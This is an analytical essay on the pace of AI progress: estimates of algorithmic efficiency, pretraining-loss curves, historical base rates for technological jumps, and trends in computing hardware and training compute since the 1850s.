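Cₘ is the capability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If αᵦ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A least-squares fit to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the paper fixed both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5, at its highest setting, at 2.65.

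Neither dates nor training compute enter this fit, so an analyst can bring them in afterwards without circularity. One way is to take all the models near a given capability and see how their training compute falls with release date. Another is to fit a line through all the models:

C = a + k·log₁₀(training compute) + r·t

If k is the gain in capability from ten times more compute, and r is the yearly gain at constant compute, then the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by r ÷ k orders of magnitude a year. The paper describes its efficiency estimates as higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

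The result depends heavily on k. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Any part of that rise that did not come from compute must have come from algorithms. The table shows the algorithmic part for three assumed values of k, assuming frontier compute grew 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

| Capability gained from ten times more compute | Gain from compute each year | Gain from algorithms each year | Implied efficiency growth |
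|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 units | 0.31 | 0.24 | 3.3x a year |
| 0.35 units | 0.24 | 0.31 | 7.4x a year |
| 0.25 units | 0.17 | 0.38 | 32x a year |

A modest disagreement about how much extra compute improves performance leads to a tenfold disagreement about algorithmic progress. If compute has a smaller effect, algorithms must have contributed more of the improvement, and it would have taken more compute to replace them.

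A single capability number also hides differences between skills. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Efficiency may therefore have grown at different rates for coding and for reading images.

### What the difference amounts to in two years

If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and efficiency grows 3x a year, then in two years a model of the same quality will need a ninth of that compute. If efficiency grows 10x a year, it will need a hundredth.

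| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed today (FLOP) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10x | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60x | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The $1 billion cluster in the earlier example would take 17 days to train this model today. Two years later, the same cluster would take just under two days if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, about four hours at 10x and seven minutes at 60x.

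The last row is included because *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3x to 60x a year. Barnett studies how governments might restrain AI development by banning training runs above a certain size. That size limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency rose, and at 60x a year it would soon have to cover small clusters that nobody monitors.

### Why the estimates differ so much

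The low end of the range matches Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x. The high end comes from Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Scher wrote about "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. In December 2025, he argued that it might be as fast as 60x a year. Progress at the frontier is the gain that better algorithms bring to the largest and most capable new models.

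Catching up can be much faster because a developer who wants to match last year's best model knows that the goal is achievable and roughly which methods worked. The developer can also make use of the better models that now exist. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They also use strong models to write or filter synthetic training data.

Distillation complicates the measurement. Suppose a model from two years ago took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a new student model matches it with 10²⁴, a 30-fold gain, or 5.5x a year. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the teacher and student together used more compute than the old model did. The student's figure is right for a developer who already has access to the teacher, but it leaves out most of the compute needed by a developer starting from nothing. Frontier developers are closer to the second case because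 they have no better model to learn from.

Post-training widens the spread of estimates further. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the capability scale although it used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. The resulting gain in efficiency is large when measured by benchmarks but hardly shows up when measured by text prediction. If an analyst also leaves out post-training compute, some of the apparent algorithmic progress is actually due to that compute.

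The compute figures are often guesses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less.

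Errors of this kind matter most over short periods. Suppose an older model used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an analyst estimates that an equally good model a year later used 2 × 10²⁶. The apparent gain is 3x, but if the newer model really used 4 × 10²⁵, the gain was 15x. Over three years, the same fivefold error would change the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.7. McCandlish's remark suggests that outsiders have been underestimating recent progress, at least at Anthropic, though he gave no figures for individual models that others could check.

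The measured rate of algorithmic progress also varies with the size of the training runs compared and the time between them, because gains can depend on scale (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

### How far to believe 60x a year

Scher's figure is more plausible than it first appears. Distillation and post-training became far more important after 2023, when Ho and colleagues' data end, so a newer estimate that includes both should be higher. The true figure is higher still if developers use less compute than analysts assume. For some purposes, catch-up is also the right thing to measure. A government that wants to know how soon a second developer could copy a dangerous model should care little whether the compute savings came from a new algorithm or from distillation.

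The estimated rate may also be too high. A catch-up estimate follows the model with the lowest recorded compute at each level of capability, and that is often a model whose compute an analyst has underestimated. This bias grows as more models come out. If compute estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest of 30 will be about 2.3 times lower than the lowest of three on average, even when all the models used the same compute. Small models may also owe part of their benchmark scores to training on similar questions, in which case they haven't fully caught up.

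Such a rate also could not last long. After five years at 60x a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.3 × 10¹⁶, which is less than AlexNet took in 2012. A chip that runs a trillion operations per second could train it in under four hours. So even if 60x is right for a recent year or two, it is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

The efficiency gain of 60x a year applies to copying an existing model, so it is the wrong number to combine with growth in frontier compute. If compute grows 5x a year, a gain of 3x means effective compute grows 15x a year, and a gain of 60x means it grows 300x. The 300x figure assumes that the gain from copying a model also applies to building one that is better than any before it.

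### OpenAI's pretraining series

Developers could settle some of these questions with their internal records. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's records in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post shows the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

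Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to the next word being "chocolate". The tester notes the probability that the model gave to each actual token (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each one, and averages the results:

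log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

The series is far from steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted a kinked line to it. On that line, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Progress before the kink was also uneven, since the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, roughly as much as the fitted line falls in that whole period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that little changed in the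 almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

When released models start improving faster, it doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up at that moment. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI's contribution to the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of research and a stock of unused compute in quick succession. On this account, ideas may have accumulated steadily while the released models improved in a burst. The comment relies on public remarks and outside estimates of how long training runs last, but it fits OpenAI's explanation well.

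Part of the curve's shape may also come from how the loss is measured. OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a new scheme cuts the same file into 90 tokens rather than 100, a model that predicts the file exactly as well as before will have a loss of 1.0 per token rather than 0.9. OpenAI changed its scheme with GPT-4o, so the change could have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it can't by itself explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. A larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss on code without an equal gain elsewhere.

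Pretraining loss would miss much of algorithmic progress even if it were measured perfectly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) stresses that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
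|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The flat stretch in OpenAI's series was therefore a pause in the kind of progress that loss measures, while post-training was advancing quickly.

OpenAI also hasn't released enough information to convert the series into a yearly efficiency gain. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, nobody can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs. A conversion would also require the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. Suppose the loss above that floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76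 would then equal a 7-fold rise in effective compute if the floor is 0.3, 21-fold if it is 0.5 and 82-fold if it is 0.6. For the same reason, a loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that algorithms improve seven times as fast.

Outsiders can check the arithmetic of METR's fit and compare the dates with public releases, but they can't recompute the data points because the test code and model weights are private. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also falls over time. But developers use different test sets and training data, so the levels of the two curves aren't comparable. A stronger check would need either an independent evaluator with access to the models, or training compute for each model, losses on a public text and an adjustment for the change in tokens.

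## How often do technologies in general jump ahead of their trend?

The broadest count of trend breaks covers technologies of all kinds, from pyramids to superconductors. Researchers at AI Impacts compiled it between 2015 and 2020 as a baseline for judging whether AI might suddenly leap ahead.

### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. This gave them around 90 suggestions, some for single inventions such as the cotton gin and others for whole trends. For each case they took up, they looked for a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin in a day, and kept it if they could find data. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, with some 50 suggestions left unexamined or unfinished.

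AI Impacts measured each jump against the earlier rate of progress. At each data point, a researcher judged when the current trend had begun and whether it was linear or exponential. The earlier rate was the average rate between the first and last points of that period, rather than the slope of a regression line.

The record for superconductors shows how this works. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and a higher temperature is better. Mercury, the first one found, worked below 4.2 kelvin in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a new ceramic reached 93, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The calculation is:

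earlier rate = (35 − 4.2) ÷ 75 years = 0.41 kelvin a year

progress in 1987 = 93 − 35 = 58 kelvin, or 141 years at the earlier rate

jump = 141 years − 1 year elapsed = 140 years

Because of the last step, if a record stays flat for a century and then catches up to its trend all at once, the advance does not count as a jump.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. An exponential through the same two early points grows 2.9% a year and would have taken 35 years to rise from 35 to 93 kelvin, which would make the jump 34 years. AI Impacts used a straight line, as it usually does when a series doesn't curve upwards.

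The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, is an even clearer example. AI Impacts put it around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, using British warships for comparison. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead counted the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899, and got 41.

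### Ten large jumps, or 88 of any size

The best-known result comes from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which describes ten events that each put at least one trend more than a century ahead.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Approximate size (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
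| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
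| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These ten events are only the large jumps that Grace also considered "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be surprising. AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists another five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and 100 years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a 1957 experiment that shot pellets into space, and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events caused jumps in trends too noisy, short or irregular for anyone to be confident. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to be more than a thousand years ahead, probably because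 records of earlier gins are missing.

The totals also depend on whether one counts events, jumps or trends. One event can cause jumps in several trends, as the 1919 flight did for both passengers and military payloads, and one trend can contain several jumps.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Robust jumps | Robust jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
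| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Grace's introduction gives 37 trends, but her summary and the project's main page both give 38. She wouldn't be surprised if more careful work changed the list of ten by an item or two, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Grace has a good explanation for the 1919 flight. Aeroplane speeds had been rising for years, more quickly than ship speeds, but no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. Once one could, the record reflected all those gains at once and roughly quadrupled. A jump in one series can therefore come from steady progress in another. Grace thinks an observer who tracked rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the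 same way.

### A rate per trend is not a rate per year

Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large robust jump. That share covers each trend's whole recorded history, which is thousands of years for tall structures but only 34 years for chess programs. It does not directly measure the chance of a jump in the next decade.

AI Impacts also gives two yearly rates for large robust jumps. The average of the trends' individual rates is about 0.1% a year, or one jump per 1,000 years. Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02% a year, or one jump per 5,000 years. The rates differ because pooling gives most of the weight to ancient trends with few data points. For example, if one trend had one jump in 100 years and another had one in 5,000 years, the average of their rates would be 0.51% a year, but the pooled rate would be two jumps in 5,100 years, or 0.04% a year.

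Neither average describes the modern era well. Of the 15 robust events, 14 happened after 1800, so a rate for the last two centuries would be higher than the pooled one. Better records and faster progress may each explain part of this concentration. Grace finds no clear increase since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

Large robust jumps were rare, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and for 38% in trends that had at least one.

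### The selection problem

AI Impacts chose its cases because someone thought they looked abrupt, so the 32% can't be the rate for technologies in general. The researchers themselves call their result a "loose upper bound" and say they wanted to learn how easy it is to find large jumps and where those jumps tend to occur. A formal estimate would have required a well-defined set of metrics with good data, which rarely exists.

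Some of the team's errors would make jumps look rarer than they are. The team studied certain trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times. Grace also came to believe that jumps are more common than she had thought. Early in the project, many suggested cases turned out to be smooth, which she took as a sign that jumps were scarce. The team later found many jumps where it hadn't been looking for them, and she concluded that the early searches had been ineffective. Still, the team selected so strongly for jumps that the share of trends with a jump is very probably too high.

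### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation and printing to condoms and roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He considered 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample).

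This method can include jumps that left no usable data, but it relies on one person's impressions. Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps, and suggested pooling several people's judgments. To compare his result with AI Impacts' figure of 32% of trends, he guessed that a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust if someone investigated them properly. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%.

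A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that it had looked into seven of the technologies Sempere credited with big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, about five of his 12, or 10% of the sample, would have large, robust jumps. This rough check supports his guess, though seven cases are too few to settle much. The commenter also warned that a broad field such as robotics has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. When Sempere split his sample into broad and narrow fields, he found big jumps in 24% of both groups, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields.

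Sempere's yearly rate needs more caution because it is based only on technologies that had a big jump. Leaving out printing, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, which he turned into roughly 1% a year. If the other 38 technologies each went 150 years after 1750 without a big jump, including them would give 11 jumps in about 6,700 years, or 0.16% a year. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying his 1% by the roughly 10% of technologies with a large robust jump, which gives 0.1%. For AI, he raised both figures by judgment, to a 30% chance of such a jump at some point and 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that has one, and said he hadn't done this in a principled way.

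The other comments mostly concern what should count as a jump. One commenter objected that, with enough hindsight, a historian can find some metric on which almost any development was smooth, so it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Sempere replied that he hadn't searched for smooth metrics, and that radar's rapid progress during the war was plain to German submarine crews. Another commenter pointed out that a system may follow the trend on one measure and jump on another that matters more. GPT-3, for example, might have been ordinary in its prediction error but exceptional at writing code. Jumps are then easier to find, but their rate depends on how many metrics one checks.

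A third dispute was over whether a jump in investment counts as a jump in technology. One commenter argued that it doesn't when developers get better results by spending more along a known scaling law. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' jumps had also come from sudden investment. (The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.) Separating investment from technology is useful for forecasting algorithmic progress but not training compute, which depends partly on spending.

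The first commenter also imagined a secret project that spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. At the growth rate the commenter used, even that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count.

### Steps and waits

Both of these studies treat jumps as exceptions to a trend, whereas *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) treats all progress as a series of steps, with performance staying flat for a while and then rising suddenly. Its data cover 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer storage, monitors and car batteries, with 804 yearly observations. For each technology and year, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale, and they counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

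Their step-and-wait model has one formula for the size of the next step and another for the time until it comes:

expected step = M × aᵢ × effect of current conditions

expected wait = K × bᵢ × effect of current conditions

M and K are the same for all technologies, while aᵢ and bᵢ describe the typical step and wait of technology i. Actual steps and waits vary randomly around these averages. The "conditions" include the year in which the technology was introduced, the number of rival technologies and the length of earlier waits. If a technology has little history, the model estimates its aᵢ and bᵢ mainly from the other technologies, and it gives more weight to the technology's own record as that record grows. The model forecasts by repeatedly adding the expected wait and then the expected step.

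Magnetic storage improved by an average of about 42% per step, with a step every 15 months. Optical storage improved 3.6-fold per step, but only about every 11 years. Most of these steps would not be jumps in AI Impacts' sense, because AI Impacts counts only progress beyond what the trend predicts for the time elapsed. Equal steps at regular intervals would not count as jumps, however large they were.

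Sood and colleagues tested the model by holding back the last five years of data for each technology and trying to predict them. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2 and 0.45 means it was off by a factor of about 1.6. Bass and Gompertz curves are S-curves, like the logistic.

| Forecast | Error using past performance only | Error with current conditions added |
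|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The step-and-wait model had the smallest error in both columns, but a forecast of no change also beat every smooth curve that used only past performance. Over five years, a slow technology may not take a step at all, which favors any model that allows for waiting. Over ten or twenty years, a forecast of no change would do far worse. The step-and-wait model's advantage also shrinks when errors are expressed as percentages of the actual level. By that measure, with current conditions added, it ties with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves at 7%.

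The sample contains no processors, and the model did less well on some of the technologies closest to computing. In the versions with conditions added, the exponential had a smaller error than the model for three of the five storage technologies and for fiber optics, the fastest-growing technology in the sample. Two of those three storage technologies had only appeared in 2002, so the model had little history to learn from.

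### What carries over to computing

AI Impacts found 73 of its 88 jumps in 16 trends that it classed as "product features", meaning qualities that people value but that aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose. Buyers of AI chips care a great deal about price-performance, so this evidence suggests that it should improve fairly smoothly. Telecommunications improved fairly smoothly, with no ten-year jump between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of data that people could send over a given distance.

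The training compute of the largest model is more like the size of the largest ship, because a single determined buyer can raise the record. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it centuries ahead of the trend. A training run five times larger than the previous record would be only about one year ahead, so a count like AI Impacts' would not include it.

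Sharp changes in growth rate were also common, and they affect long forecasts more than one-off jumps do. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. For instance, land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour each year to gaining 164 around the time that jet-powered cars appeared. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in an AI trend would be a reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

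The AI Impacts count provides no base rate for slowdowns, because it records only progress that comes ahead of trend. For example, it includes the Egyptians' sudden rise in the record for the tallest structure, which reached 146.5 meters within about a century. It leaves out the pause of nearly 4,000 years that followed, until Lincoln Cathedral broke the record in 1311.

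## How often have the trends in computing hardware and training compute changed pace?

Progress in computing has slowed down as well as sped up, so its history includes the kind of slowdowns that the AI Impacts count leaves out. Records cover the cost of computation since 1850, the training compute of AI models since 1952 and, more recently, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

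### The 1940s and after

The longest series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007). One unit of computing power is roughly that of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For each later machine, Nordhaus estimated the cost of owning and running it and divided that cost by its speed. The cost of computation fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, after adjusting for inflation.

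Nearly all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Before the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four contests out of five. But relays and then vacuum tubes were already replacing gears. The typical machine ran at less than one cycle per second from 1900 to 1939 and at 25,000 in the 1940s. Nordhaus found that 1944 fitted best as the year the trend broke, though the data could not clearly separate it from neighbouring years.

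He then fitted a line that could bend every ten years from 1945. The table converts his results into yearly growth in computation per dollar.

| Period | Yearly growth | Change from the previous period, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01x | |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57x | 6.8 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53x | 0.2 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44x | 0.6 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24x | 1.9 |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10x | 6.3 |
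| 1995–2006 | 1.84x | 1.2 |

The pace clearly changed only in 1945 and 1985. Transistors entered computers in the mid-1950s and the first microprocessor appeared in 1971, but growth did not speed up after either. Most new technologies seem to have kept the trend going rather than changed its pace.

The data before 1940 are poor. Nordhaus had only 12 machines with prices and speeds he considered reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. This uncertainty matters little for the first break because computation per dollar improved about 90-fold in a decade.

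The break in 1985 is harder to interpret. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before it, and with a second method the slowdown appears in the 1960s and 1970s instead. Part of the slowdown may come from a change in the kind of machine he sampled. The typical 1980s computer in his sample had half the memory of the typical 1970s one, presumably because small personal computers had replaced larger machines.

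### The end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, chipmakers could make transistors smaller, fit more of them on a chip and run them faster, all without using more power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to reach a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance falls to 0.7, engineers lower the voltage to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors at half the power use the same total power as before.

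This stopped working because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. But as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows exponentially. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, which is about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as the larger one did, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power and overheats.

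Chipmakers kept adding transistors but stopped raising clock speeds. In Nordhaus's data, the typical clock speed rose from 182 MHz in the 1990s to 1.8 GHz in 2000–2006, or about 1.3x a year. Had clock speeds kept growing at that pace from 3 GHz in 2005, they would have passed 700 GHz by 2025, but desktop processors reach only about 6 GHz.

The extra transistors went largely into additional cores, separate units that each run their own instructions. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) measured the effect using standard test scores for how quickly a computer finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time (its throughput). Single-task speed improved more slowly from about 2005, but throughput kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015. More cores don't help with a task whose steps must follow one another. Training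 an AI model consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so the stall in clock speeds affected it much less.

Coyle and Hampton also extended Nordhaus's work on costs. They state their rates as base-ten logarithms written as percentages, which are easy to misread. An average decline of "1.4% per year" after 2015 is really a fall in cost of about 3%. Converted into yearly growth in computation per dollar, their results are:

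| Hardware | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, throughput on whole-number tasks | 1.79x | 1.29x | 1.12x |
| Ordinary processors, single-task speed on whole-number tasks | 1.29x | 1.15x | 1.06x |
| Ordinary processors, average of four tests | 1.57x | 1.23x | 1.03x |
| Graphics processors (from 2006) | | 1.39x | 1.21x |
| Mixed index, rapid shift to graphics processors | 1.57x | 1.23x | 1.21x |

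The paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". This conflicts with the paper's results, which show lower growth after 2005 for every test and every index that goes back that far.

The slowdown after 2015 is less certain. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had just ended, but chose 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly, so that year was not derived from the data. The size of the slowdown also depends on which chips people bought. The pace barely changed if graphics processors grew from 1% of use in 2006 to about half by 2022, but growth fell from 1.23x to 1.04x if they reached only 5%.

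After 2015, the cost of single-task speed on decimal arithmetic rose by about 15% a year, for reasons that have little to do with physics. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar applications may have pushed up prices, and that chip shortages after 2020 raised them further.

### Graphics processors and smaller numbers

Graphics processors were designed to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once, as does AI training. According to Brian's forum post on diminishing returns in machine learning, Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers use graphics processors for other purposes, in 2007, and a library for neural networks in 2014. Google introduced its own AI chip, the TPU, in 2016. Google claimed that TPUs ran its models 15 to 30 times faster than the standard chips it compared them with, but Brian suspected exaggeration because Google wasn't deploying TPUs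 as aggressively as such an advantage would justify.

Brian argues that developers can remove a given inefficiency only once. Moving a program from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor may make it many times faster, but the next graphics processor brings only the usual improvement. In the terms used here, the move is a jump rather than a change of pace. This point still holds, although Brian also concluded that AI as a whole was close to slowing down, which now looks wrong.

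Lower precision is another one-off gain. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move, so halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well. According to Epoch AI, new number formats took three to four years to spread in past cycles. A doubling spread over three and a half years multiplies annual growth by about 1.22. If price-performance at a fixed precision grows 1.3x a year, a developer would see growth of almost 1.6x a year during the switch to a new format and 1.3x again afterwards. Someone who measured only the years of the switch could mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

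Recent estimates of price-performance growth are fairly close. The highest is the 1.49x a year since 2023 given earlier. In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions reported an Epoch AI figure of 1.37x a year. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13, which implies about 1.33x a year. All three exceed the 1.21x a year that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors after 2015. Hardware may have sped up again, but the difference is not good evidence of a break, because the newer figures cover AI chips and AI supercomputers while the older one covers graphics processors in general at 32-bit precision.

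### Training compute after 2010

The clearest break in training compute came around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects compute estimates for 123 milestone systems, chosen mainly for their influence or results. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 (interval 17 to 29) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 (interval 5.0 to 6.2), so annual growth rose from 1.5x to 4.4x.

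Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, or one every three years, so the earlier rate is imprecise, but the two intervals are still far apart. The result also hardly depends on when the second period starts, since starting it in 2012 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. The trend line is steeper from 2010 on, with no visible jump that year.

The old rate was close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers apparently spent similar amounts on each project and relied on better chips to increase training compute. Better chips alone could not have produced the growth of 4.4x a year after 2010. Price-performance of graphics processors grew 1.39x a year until 2015, so another factor of about 3.2 a year must have come from elsewhere, mostly from more chips and longer training runs.

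### Why OpenAI's doubling time was too short

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had estimated a much faster pace. It found that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (11.6x a year). Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the Sevilla paper, put the doubling time closer to six months and concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the pace of growth by about a factor of two.

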